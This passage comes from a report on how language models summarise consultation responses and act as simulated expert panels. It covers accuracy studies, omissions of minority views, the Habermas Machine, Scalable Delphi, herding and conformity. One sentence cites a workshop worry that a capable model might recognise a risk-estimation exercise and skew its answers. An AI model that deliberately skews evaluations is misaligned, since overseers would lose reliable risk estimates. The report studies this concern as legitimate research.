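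Suppose a shopkeeper replies that a ban on posters would cost her £40 a week, that it wouldn't stop anyone eating crisps, and that fruit is too expensive. The tool can match her last point to "making healthy food cheaper", but none of the three themes covers lost income. The department counts her as wanting cheaper healthy food, and readers of the summary don't learn that she opposed the ban.

| Step | What can be lost | How to check it |
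|---|---|---|
| Finding themes | Points that few people made, or that a broad heading hides | People draw up their own list without seeing the tool's |
| Assigning responses to themes | Points that the tool misread, or that fit no theme | People mark a sample without seeing the tool's marks |
| Counting | How strongly people hold a view, and why | Ordinary software repeats the count |
| Writing the summary | Disagreement within a theme, and minority views | Respondents judge whether it covers what they wrote |

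Human coding, in which people do the same job by hand, works best as a check on the second step, because two people can mark the same response using the same list of themes. It is a weaker check on the first step, because there is no single correct list of themes.

### Finding the themes

Language models are good at labelling passages of text, which analysts call coding. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators who didn't know who had written each label preferred the model's labels to experienced researchers' labels 61% of the time.

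Grouping the labels into themes seems harder. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) compared GPT-5 with human coders using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 when two groupings match no better than chance and 1 when identical. The index averaged 0.61 for the labels and 0.54 for the themes. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), researchers found nine themes, while two versions of GPT-4o found six each. A third of the researchers' themes were missing from both models' results. The researchers' themes focused more on emotional distress and personal circumstances, while the models' themes focused more on systems and procedures.

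A summary can also lose a theme even when it keeps every remark that supports it. In *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), a study of how people interact with robots, the human analysts had a theme called "power dynamics", about feeling in control. The model spread those remarks over three of its own themes, so a reader of its list would not see that participants shared a concern about control. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) found that a model produced fewer and much larger themes than a human analyst, which makes such losses more likely.

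These studies are small. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports the largest blind test, which used an earlier version of the tool that the department used for its transport exercise. Human analysts had identified 165 themes across 11 questions, and the tool independently found 124 of them (75%). The share ranged from 57% to 85% depending on the question.

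Half of the tool's themes matched nothing on the human lists. These could be real themes that the analysts missed, points they thought too minor to include, or inventions, and the department did not establish which. A language model matched the themes, though the developers had first tested its matches against human decisions.

It is hard to say whether 75% is good without a human benchmark. The department looked for studies in which two human teams had drawn up separate lists of themes from the same responses, but found none. A second team of analysts might have found 90% of the first team's themes, or only 60%. Commissioning a few such comparisons would be cheap and would provide a benchmark.

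### Who merges the themes

Tools usually generate far more themes than anyone wants to read, and then merge them. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, describes a Cambridge study by Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle that shows how much depends on this step. They analysed 63 United Nations documents about AI in four ways:

| Method | What it produced |
|---|---|
| Five experts reading by hand | The standard of depth for the other methods |
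| A statistical topic model, which finds words that occur together | 14 rough topics, with no quotations |
| A custom version of GPT-4 following a written protocol | 713 codes with quotations, from which the researchers built 12 themes |
| A script that sent each document to a GPT model | 473 codes with quotations and 57 overlapping themes, merged into nine |

All four methods found the same core subjects, such as human rights and security, but only the experts caught what the texts left implicit. The script produced 57 themes because it processed each document separately. Reducing them to nine took two more passes, using criteria that the researchers wrote. Different criteria would have produced a different set of themes, so Leam argues that whoever writes the criteria decides which themes exist, even in a process that looks fully automatic.

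The study used a 2024 model and policy documents, which are longer and more carefully written than consultation responses. Better models may well catch more of what a text implies, but someone would still have to decide how broad the themes should be.

The first live test of Consult showed that merging responses into themes can lose some of the points people raise. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports on the test, which used a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Officials approved a list of themes for each of six questions, the tool assigned responses to them, and reviewers corrected its work. Reviewers could mark a response as "Other" if it raised a point that wasn't on the list. They did this 793 times, and the tool only 47 times.

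Some of these marks were mistakes or a way to record a negative tone. But the reviewers later said that the tool had already included most of the missing themes in a longer list. It lost them when it condensed that list, before it assigned any responses. Later versions of the process had officials work from the longer list, which is a sensible and easy remedy.

### Assigning responses to themes

The usual measure for this step is the F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer agrees with, and recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found:

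F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the tool marks a response with themes A and B, and the reviewer marks it with A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The evaluators calculate this for each response and take the average.

| Exercise | Did reviewers start from the tool's marks? | F1, tool against people |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scottish cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 |
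| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 |
| Transport tool, blind test | No | 0.75 |
| Transport tool, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 |

The transport tool scored much higher when reviewers edited its marks than when they worked alone. Anchoring, which the Department for Transport names as a risk, could explain the gap of 0.18, but the two tests also used different questions, responses and people, which may have contributed. An evaluator could measure the effect of anchoring by giving the same responses to two groups of reviewers and showing the tool's marks to only one group.

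The largest test by far was a consultation on reforms to British disability benefits. For the Incubator for AI's later *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people checked 87,738 responses to it. The Incubator, the government unit that built Consult, reports that reviewers agreed with the tool more often than with each other. They left its themes unchanged for 73% of responses, while two reviewers of the same response gave identical themes 65% of the time.

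This result is weaker than it sounds, because both reviewers started from Consult's marks. Suppose each reviewer changed the marks on 27% of the responses at random, independently of the other. Each would agree with the tool 73% of the time, but both would leave a mark unchanged only 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73). Unless they happened to make the same changes, they would agree with each other far less than with the tool, even if the tool's marks were poor.

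The two figures also come from different phases of the exercise, and officials gave feedback on the themes in between. A smaller test on responses from a campaign shows how much scores can differ between phases. In the first phase, Consult's F1 scores against two reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below the reviewers' 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, its score against one reviewer was 0.86. The tool's accuracy probably hadn't doubled, so either the themes had become clearer or the reviewers had become more willing to accept its labels.

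A third exercise, on the water industry in England and Wales, produced the most quoted figures. According to MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025), Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses for £240, and experts checked the results in 22 hours. Its sorting matched that of at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the two groups matched each other 55% of the time.

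Those two percentages aren't comparable, because Consult had two chances to match. Suppose agreement means giving a response exactly the same themes. Consult matched neither group on 17% of responses and at least one group on the other 83%. The two groups agreed with each other on 55%, so all three agreed on at least 55 − 17 = 38% and at most 55%. Responses where all three agreed count towards Consult's agreement with both groups, so its two agreement rates add up to between 121% and 138%. On average, Consult therefore agreed with a single group on between 60.5% and 69% of responses. This is still above 55%, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the published figures.

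The results suggest that current tools assign themes about as consistently as a human reviewer does. The best support is the blind transport test, in which nobody could anchor on the tool. For the questions in that test with a human comparison, the tool generally agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

### What the errors do to the counts

Officials usually care more about which themes are common than about any single response, and errors in individual responses can cancel out. Makinson and colleagues found that correcting Consult's marks moved most themes by about one place or less in the ranking. On one question, though, the tool wrongly ranked theme A first, with 318 responses to theme B's 277. After correction, B had 329 and A had 250.

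The Incubator for AI found that themes moved even less in the benefits consultation, by half a place on average. It left out themes that fewer than 5% of responses mentioned, because small changes can move them a long way. That is reasonable for a ranking, but it means the check does not cover minority views.

Some tools assign too few themes and others too many. In the benefits exercise, people reviewing Consult's output added themes almost three times as often as they removed them. The tool in the blind transport test found 90% of the themes that people had assigned, but people agreed with only 71% of the themes it assigned. At those rates, it would assign a theme that belongs to 100 responses to about 127, and 37 of those would be wrong. Departments using different tools therefore shouldn't compare their percentages.

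The Department for Transport also hoped that the model's own confidence would show which marks to distrust, but the model was almost certain of every mark, including those that reviewers thought wrong. In the terms of the classical model, it was badly overconfident. The department instead publishes confidence intervals, which it calculates by repeatedly resampling the marked responses. These show how much a percentage might vary with a different set of respondents, but they don't include the tool's mistakes, which could matter more than sampling variation when thousands of people have replied.

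Both government teams looked for bias against particular groups. Consult's F1 score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who didn't. The transport team found no consistent pattern by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or language, although its respondents came from an online research panel and probably wrote better English than some members of the public. Neither test covers how the tools find themes. The only related evidence is that reviewers marked about 4.4% of responses as fitting no theme, whether or not the person had a disability.

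Errors also build up from one step to the next. The blind test of assigning themes gave the tool the human analysts' list of themes, so it didn't measure how well the tool could find themes itself. In a 2024 study by Francis and colleagues, cited by the Department for Transport, models had to find the themes and then assign them, and the best F1 score against human analysts was only 0.45. Models have improved a lot since, but an organisation that wants to know how well its whole process works should still test it from start to finish.

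### Do summaries leave out minority views?

Some systems have a language model summarise the responses directly, without any counting. The most thorough study of this is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote ten questions on subjects such as tipping, tariffs and refugees, and collected written opinions from 300 Americans on each, 3,000 in all. Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote a total of 750 summaries of sets of these opinions.

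Another 4,500 people then judged the summaries, six to each. Every judge first wrote an opinion on the question, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- representativeness, or how well it reflected the judge's own view
- informativeness
- neutrality
- policy approval, or whether the judge would be happy for policymakers to use it

The judges also compared the summary with a second one. They had not written the opinions being summarised, so a low rating could mean that nobody in the original group shared their view. Asking people whether a summary reflects their own view is a good test when they wrote the opinions, because they know what they meant.

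The researchers used the ratings to train a small model that predicts what a person with a given opinion would think of a summary. Its predictions correlated with people's actual ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose language model. The researchers then used it to score summaries by 18 models: three from OpenAI, two each from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, one from xAI and eight sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 Mini scored highest at 0.622 and the smallest Qwen3 lowest at 0.550. All of these models have since been superseded.

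To study minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and defined minority opinions in two ways. The first group was opinions from people who thought most Americans disagreed with them. The second was opinions that software identified as unusual in content, such as a claim that tariffs help to restart conversations about race. The two groups hardly overlapped.

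| | Tariffs | How AI has changed your life |
|---|---|---|
| Gap for people who felt they were in a minority | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Average gap for unusual opinions | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The gap is how much lower the minority's representativeness score was than everyone else's. Across all ten questions, the average gap for unusual opinions was 0.036, and every model's gap was between 0.031 and 0.040. The gap for randomly chosen groups of the same size was 0.001. On the 1-to-5 scale that people used, a gap of 0.036 is about 0.3 points, and a gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 points.

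The effect is consistent but fairly small, and it is debatable whether it is a fault. One of the unusual opinions came from someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, which no sensible summary of 1,000 opinions would mention. Unusual opinions will always be harder to cover in a short text, whoever writes it. The comparison with random groups rules out group size as the cause, but not this difficulty. The study had no summaries written by people, so it does not show whether the models do worse than a human analyst.

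The scores for minority views also depend on the trained judge. When Zhu and colleagues checked it on the five models that people had rated, its ranking for representativeness correlated at 0.60 with the human ranking. A random ranking would do at least that well about one time in six. These scores are therefore strong evidence that the judge treats minority opinions differently, but weaker evidence that the people who hold them would feel left out.

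The order of the opinions made little difference. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5 Mini and a mid-sized Qwen3 model the first 500 and then all 1,000 opinions on both questions, and calculated how well the summaries represented the opinions at each position in the list. The scores showed no consistent trend. Their data therefore don't support the order bias that their introduction mentions as a finding. They tested only two models, though, so it is still sensible to shuffle the responses, as the transport tool does for each of its simulated analysts.

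### The Habermas Machine

None of these systems lets the people it summarises reply. The best-known one that does is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who based his account of democracy on reasoned discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It helps a small group, typically of about five people, to find a statement they can endorse:

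1. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from the opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to choose the most promising ones.
4. The members rank those drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
5. Each member writes a critique of the winning statement.
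6. The language model uses the critiques to write new drafts, the second model predicts the rankings again, and the members take a final vote.

The voting rule compares the drafts in pairs, and a draft that would beat each of the others head-to-head wins. This protects the group from a draft that a few people love and most dislike, but it doesn't account for how strongly members feel. A draft that three members slightly prefer beats the alternative even if two others find it unacceptable. The critiques are therefore the main way for a minority to change the result.

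More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was slight, and the mediators were other participants, not professionals. The more important finding may be that a machine could mediate at all, since it can serve thousands of groups at once. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the exercise with a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

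Tessler and colleagues also examined whether the statements reflected dissent. They converted the texts into numbers that represent their meaning and measured how close each statement was to each opinion. The successful statements included the dissenters' points while still reflecting the majority view. This is somewhat reassuring, but closeness in meaning is a loose test. "Some members worry about the cost" is close to a detailed objection about cost, but it may not satisfy anyone who raised that objection.

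Melanie Garson, a conflict resolution specialist at University College London, pointed out that some minorities are too small to influence a group's statement, even though the outcome may affect them most. Members also never talk to each other, so they can't explain their views or learn why others disagree. But writing privately may protect quieter members from dominant ones, and Dalkey made the same argument for anonymity in Delphi. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that the system doesn't check facts or keep people on topic. A group that shares a misconception can therefore produce a clear statement of it that is popular with members.

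The third step has had less attention. It assumes that a model can predict from one written opinion how someone will judge a draft. The trained judge in the study by Zhu and colleagues performs a similar, though not identical, task, and its correlation of 0.48 leaves most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained. A rough prediction is good enough to discard bad drafts before people vote, but it would be a poor substitute for the vote, which a developer might be tempted to drop to save time.

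De and colleagues have since applied the same idea to notes on misleading social media posts. In their *Supernotes* project, a language model combined several users' draft notes on a post, and a second model selected the version that people of differing views were likely to find helpful. Enríquez and colleagues would still leave formal decisions to people, who benefit from justifying their views to each other.

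### What a Delphi panellist can do that a respondent can't

A Delphi facilitator also condenses many opinions into a short text, but the panellists read it before the next round. If it leaves out a panellist's argument, that panellist can notice and make the argument again, so the facilitator learns of the omission without having to look for it. The shopkeeper who opposed the poster ban, however, sees the summary only when the government publishes its response, and ministers may already have decided by then.

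The Habermas Machine is closer to Delphi in this respect, but Delphi panellists revise their own estimates and can go on disagreeing, and the spread of their answers stays on record. Members of a Habermas Machine group revise a shared text, so a reader of the final statement can't see how much disagreement is left. Publishing the final votes and critiques with the statement would solve this. Enríquez and colleagues describe how online platforms such as Pol.is show participants the distribution of opinions while the discussion is still open.

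A second round carries the same risks of herding and dropout as in a Delphi study. A consultation is safer if it collects all the original responses first and uses the second round only to correct the summary.

### Letting people correct the summary

A few tools already do this. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, which records small-group conversations on participants' phones and produces an analysis while they are still in the room, so they can challenge and refine it. The description comes from a consultant's blog, and there appears to be no published test of whether such corrections make a summary more accurate.

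The British Home Office's summaries of asylum interviews show why correction is needed. A language model writes them for the officials who decide the claims. Each summary covers one speaker instead of thousands, but the people affected have an even greater interest in accuracy. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of the 203 summaries the department checked failed. Applicants can correct the record of their interview but aren't allowed to see the summary, although they are the people most likely to spot a mistake in it.

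As a limited first step, a department could email each respondent the themes that the tool had assigned to their response and ask whether any were wrong or missing. The shopkeeper would see "making healthy food cheaper" and could add that she opposed the ban. She would not see anyone else's views, so they could not influence her corrections. The department would get thousands of checks from the people who know best what they meant. Some respondents would add new arguments, so the department should keep corrections separate from late submissions.

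The department could also test the written summary by sending a draft to a random sample of respondents and asking whether it covers their main point. A random sample of 300 would include only about six people from a group that makes up 2% of respondents. The department should therefore also use software like that of Zhu and colleagues to select some people with unusual responses, and report their answers separately. Half of each sample could instead receive a summary written by an official, which would provide the comparison with human-written summaries that the research so far lacks.

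### Linking each claim to its responses

People can correct a claim only if they can find out where it came from. The Cambridge protocol required the model to attach a quotation to every code. Leam reports that this let the researchers check the codes against the documents, which was necessary because GPT-4 sometimes produced spurious output. The topic model gave no quotations, so Leam recommends it only for a rough overview. The transport tool records which early themes went into each final one. Officials who used it said they valued this, but the survey had only 15 respondents and didn't measure whether they caught more errors.

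Linking each claim in a summary to the responses behind it helps readers find claims that the responses don't support. For example, a summary might say that many drivers want more bus lanes when the link leads to only three people. But even if every link is sound, readers can't tell from the links whether the summary left something out, such as a shopkeeper's lost income.

To find omissions, an official has to start from the responses and check them against the summary. The official can draw responses at random, list the points in each, and look for them in the final text. When a point is missing, the records of the earlier steps show where it was lost. In the Scottish consultation, the missing points were on the long list of themes but were lost when the tool merged them, so the remedy was to change how it merged themes. If the points had never been on that list, the department would have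 had to change how the tool read the responses.

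## Language models as panellists, and how they copy one another

People can object if an AI system summarises their opinions wrongly. That check is missing when a panel of language models produces the opinions, so an analyst has to compare them with known answers or with human experts' judgments.

### How Scalable Delphi works

A three-round Delphi study with human experts typically takes three to four months. Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz, computer scientists at a German security research centre, designed *Scalable Delphi* to produce the same kind of estimate in minutes. It works like this:

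1. The analyst writes a question and a briefing that contains the evidence.
2. Five instances of a language model answer separately, each with instructions to adopt a different persona. For questions about cyberattacks, the personas are a defensive security specialist, an engineer who takes malware apart, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each gives an estimate, a plausible range and a rationale.
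3. Another instance acts as the mediator. It reports the spread of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without naming anyone or recommending a figure.
4. The panellists read this feedback and confirm or revise their estimates.
5. The analyst pools the final estimates. Lorenz and Fritz use the mean for most quantities, the median where a few estimates may be very large, and averaged distributions with equal weights where panellists give percentiles.

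Putting a human panel's five questions to GPT-5.1 in this way took 55 calls to the model and five minutes, and cost $1.69. Lorenz and Fritz also used Claude Opus 4.1 throughout, and GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Llama-4 Maverick for some tests. Newer models have since been released.

### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the true values of the quantities such a panel is meant to estimate, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panel on a related task. Three sets of cybersecurity problems, BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym, have published success rates for 10 to 23 AI agents (language models with software that lets them act). They hid one success rate at a time, showed the panel the others with a description of each agent, and asked for the missing figure. They averaged five first-round estimates, so they did not test the mediator or the second round.

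| | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true rates, GPT-5.1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Correlation with the true rates, Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Average error, GPT-5.1 (percentage points) | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Average error, Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Average error of guessing the mean of the visible rates | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |

GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 did about as well as these two models. Llama-4 Maverick did worse, particularly on Cybench, where its correlation was 0.74.

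The task was easier than these correlations suggest. BountyBench includes three kinds of task, and agents fix security flaws far more often than they detect them. Guessing the average for each kind of task already gives a correlation of 0.79 with the true rates, and within a single kind the panels' correlation was only 0.71. The panel could also place the missing agent between similar ones. In one rationale, GPT-4o was placed at about 30% because it was weaker than one listed agent and stronger than another. This reasoning is sensible, but someone estimating the effect of an unprecedented technology has no such list of similar cases.

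Two further checks support the method. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations fell to 0.30, −0.22 and −0.40, so the panel had been using its knowledge of the agents and not just patterns in the numbers. The models also hadn't simply memorised the answers. When they had to recall the Cybench results without the list, GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points on average and Claude Opus 4.1 by 13.4.

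The ranges were less reliable than the best guesses. The panellists' plausible ranges contained the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The prompt didn't specify how often a range should contain the true value, so the panellists' overconfidence can't be measured exactly. Still, a client who reads that a value lies "plausibly between 20% and 30%" would expect it to fall there more than 39% of the time. An analyst could use seed questions to widen the ranges, as Epstein and colleagues did.

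### Two panels of cybersecurity experts

Lorenz and Fritz also compared their panel with two groups of human experts who had estimated how much AI helps criminals.

The smaller study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), was a pilot in which experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a language model's help. The experts saw five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, they assumed it was the hardest the model could reliably solve.

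The experts met online for two hours and followed the IDEA protocol in two groups. For each task, they had seven and a half minutes to study it and make a private estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half to revise their estimates. Only seven of the 20 people invited answered every question, and the researchers excluded the responses of two experts who had misunderstood what they were asked.

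The briefing put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts raised this to between 30% and 35% for the models of early 2025, and to between 40% and 65% for a model that could solve all five tasks. The 25% came from professional forecasters, so it was reasonable to start from it. But the model panel received the same figure, so the two panels' agreement on the easiest tasks may be partly due to the briefing.

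The larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covered a ransomware attack from start to finish. Nine experts estimated the number of criminal groups, how often they would attack, their chance of success at each stage and the damage. They gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that such a model can have tens of quantities, each needing an estimate at five levels of AI capability. The experts therefore worked in their own time over a longer period.

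Because of this workload, Murray and colleagues also tried simulated experts. The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were close to the human ones, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, often rose much less with AI than the humans' estimates did. They also predicted less total risk than the humans, and the gap grew with the difficulty of the tasks that the AI could solve. They were less uncertain than the humans, especially at the highest levels of capability, where there is least evidence. One human expert checked all the simulated experts' estimates of AI's effect for implausible values. The researchers advise against using the exact results for decisions.

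### How closely the model panels agreed with people

Lorenz and Fritz put the questions from both studies to GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, whose training data ended before either study appeared. Fritz co-authored the ransomware study, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

On the malware questions, GPT-5.1 differed from one of the two human groups by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.1 differed from the same group by 12.8. The two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 must have differed from the other group by at least 11.6. A model can't closely match two groups of experts who disagree this much, so differing from experts by no more than they differ from each other is a weak test.

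The ransomware comparison showed good agreement on probabilities but poor agreement on some counts. The table gives the final medians for the most capable AI that the panels considered.

| | Figure without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Both models' rationales mentioned the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a crowded criminal market. GPT-5.1 estimated that these limits would allow roughly 2.7 times as many groups, and Claude Opus 4.1 about 18 times as many. Someone who read only the rationales would not have known that the panels disagreed so much. Asking each panellist to estimate how much each limit reduces the total might have exposed the difference.

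For a third comparison, *Scalable Delphi* repeated an earlier expert study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. With strong warming, both models' medians for 2050 were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120, although the paper concludes that its model panels agree with experts in the near term and diverge later. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. The original study also predates the models' training data, which may have included reports of its results.

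An advantage of using language models is that an elicitation can be repeated easily. Lorenz and Fritz added observations made after the original study without having to reconvene a panel, and GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. It is unclear whether they should have fallen that far, because the new observations covered only a few years and the departure from the earlier trend was within the margin of error for all three ice sheets.

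### The ransom question

One disagreement between the models and the human experts came from the wording of a question. According to the ransomware briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The question was worded as the mean ransom across all successful attacks, but the researchers wanted the average among victims who pay, and the human experts answered on that basis. In both model panels, four of the five panellists instead started from $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000.

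The models' interpretation was arguably closer to the literal wording, but an analyst who applied the 30% separately in a risk calculation would have counted it twice. When Lorenz and Fritz specified that they wanted the amount paid by victims who pay, every panellist's estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000.

In the original version, the second round made the Claude panel worse. The mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and said that one expert's estimate was notably higher. That panellist, the only one to interpret the question as intended, cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because it was an outlier. Its counterpart on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and explained that the others were probably mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

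The mediator could have prevented this by asking why one estimate was three times as high as the others. A human facilitator might have made the same mistake, but could also have telephoned the panellist who gave that estimate. The equivalent for a model panel is to have each panellist restate the question in its own words and show its starting figure before estimating. This would have helped particularly with Claude Opus 4.1, which didn't mention the $165,000 in its written rationales. Lorenz and Fritz found the figure only in the model's reasoning traces, the working it produces before its answer.

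### Five personas provide little diversity

Personas are supposed to provide the variety that a human panel gets from people with different careers. Lorenz and Fritz measured how much they contribute by comparing first-round and final answers to the ransomware questions:

| Average difference between two panellists | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
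| Same persona, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Changing the model made twice as much difference as changing the persona. Nearly all of the difference between models remained after the feedback, while personas on the same model almost converged. In a separate test on the malware questions, the researchers replaced the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters". The panel's estimates changed by 3.0 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 with Claude Opus 4.1, so the specialists' professions added little.

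The final spread of a single-model panel is therefore almost useless as a measure of uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the disagreement between models instead. Even these can understate the uncertainty, because different models can make the same error. Four of the five panellists on each panel misinterpreted the ransom question, although the two models came from different companies.

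How much a larger panel helps depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated, which can't be judged from the differences between their answers. Measuring the correlation requires questions with known answers. *Scalable Delphi* reports benchmark results for such questions, but it gives each model's accuracy separately, without the correlation between their errors. A rough calculation, using invented figures similar in size to the measured ones, shows how much this correlation could matter.

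Suppose the five personas on one model share an error with a standard deviation of 6 points, and each adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation between their errors is then 36 ÷ (36 + 4), or 0.9. The formula for the effective number of judgments gives 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.9), so the five personas are equivalent to about 1.1 independent panellists. If feedback reduces the standard deviation of the individual errors to 0.4 points, that number falls to almost exactly one.

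Now suppose that each panellist runs on a different company's model, and that more of each model's error is specific to that model, so the correlation between their errors is 0.6. Five models are then worth about 1.5 independent judgments, which is an improvement but still far from five. An organisation can measure the actual correlation by giving every model the same 50 or so seed questions, subtracting the true answer from each response, and correlating the errors.

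### Doubts at the 2026 workshop

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop on AI risk at which twenty-two specialists discussed simulated experts. One of its co-authors, Malcolm Murray, is also the first author of both studies with human experts. Some participants objected that the approach was new and that nobody had shown it to be valid. Many also wanted to find out whether it could work, because few people understand both AI and fields such as cybersecurity well enough to serve on a panel.

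Jackson and colleagues also worry that using language models to estimate the dangers of language models is circular, and that a sufficiently capable model might recognise the purpose of the exercise and skew its answers. This matters less for questions about drug resistance or sea level. Their other concern is that policymakers may distrust a simulated panel even if it is more accurate than a human one.

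They also note that the estimates may be internally consistent without being accurate, and that human groups disagree too much to provide a firm standard. For research on simulated experts, they consider it more important to compare different models than different prompts. Personas had only a small effect in Lorenz and Fritz's tests, which suggests that this priority is right.

### Cascades when models see a running count

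Scalable Delphi collects every first-round estimate before giving the models any feedback. When models instead answer one after another and are shown a running count of earlier answers, the first few answers have much more influence.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies how language models copy one another by adapting Music Lab, a well-known experiment from 2006. In the original, people chose from 48 unfamiliar songs, either with or without seeing how often others had downloaded each one. The new version used 48 newly generated songs, with titles and lyrics but no sound. Each simulated listener had a demographic profile and favourite genres. It picked four titles, read their lyrics, and decided which songs to recommend.

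For each of 13 models, 1,440 listeners chose songs without seeing any recommendation counts, which measured each song's own appeal. Eight separate groups of 720 saw a running count of recommendations. Another eight groups saw the count and a list sorted by popularity. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-Next 80B and three sizes of Gemma 3.

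Seeing the counts moved every model's recommendations away from its independent choices. With counts alone, the models moved on average about nine times as far as people had, and with a sorted list, about four times as far. For all 13 models, when the list was sorted, the first 30 listeners' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's own appeal did. Chance early choices could therefore make a mediocre song a hit in one group and leave it unnoticed in another.

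Human listeners partly corrected such accidents. In 15 of the 16 human groups that saw download counts, popularity matched the songs' appeal better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The models did not consistently improve, and their average change was close to zero when the lists were sorted.

More capable models generally herded less. With sorted lists, the outcomes for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than those for people. Newer models may do better still, although herding less did not guarantee that a model's groups recovered from a bad start. The comparison with people is loose, because the people listened to music and downloaded it while the models read lyrics and recommended them. An analyst running a model panel can avoid herding by hiding all counts until every panellist has answered.

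### Resisting wrong peers and learning from right ones

Hiding the other answers throughout the exercise would prevent herding, but panellists could not then correct each other's mistakes. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured both herding and correction in 23 open models, including Gemma 3 27B and Yi-1.5-34B.

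Each model first answered a question alone, then saw the answers of several supposed peers and answered again. *Resistance* is the share of correct answers that a model keeps when all the peers give the same wrong answer. *Receptivity* is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when all the peers are right. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer for the peers' wrong one.

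| Peers | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard science (GPQA) | Obscure facts (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority, one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Wrong peers who say they are certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |

A model that can't check an answer should probably defer to four peers who agree, so some of this movement is reasonable. Some of the original answers were also lucky guesses. A model more likely knew the answers it had kept when facing one wrong peer, but four wrong peers still reversed 14.7% of those answers on general knowledge and 34.4% on hard science. Models that were more accurate on the multiple-choice questions gave in less often, but a model's size didn't predict how often it gave in.

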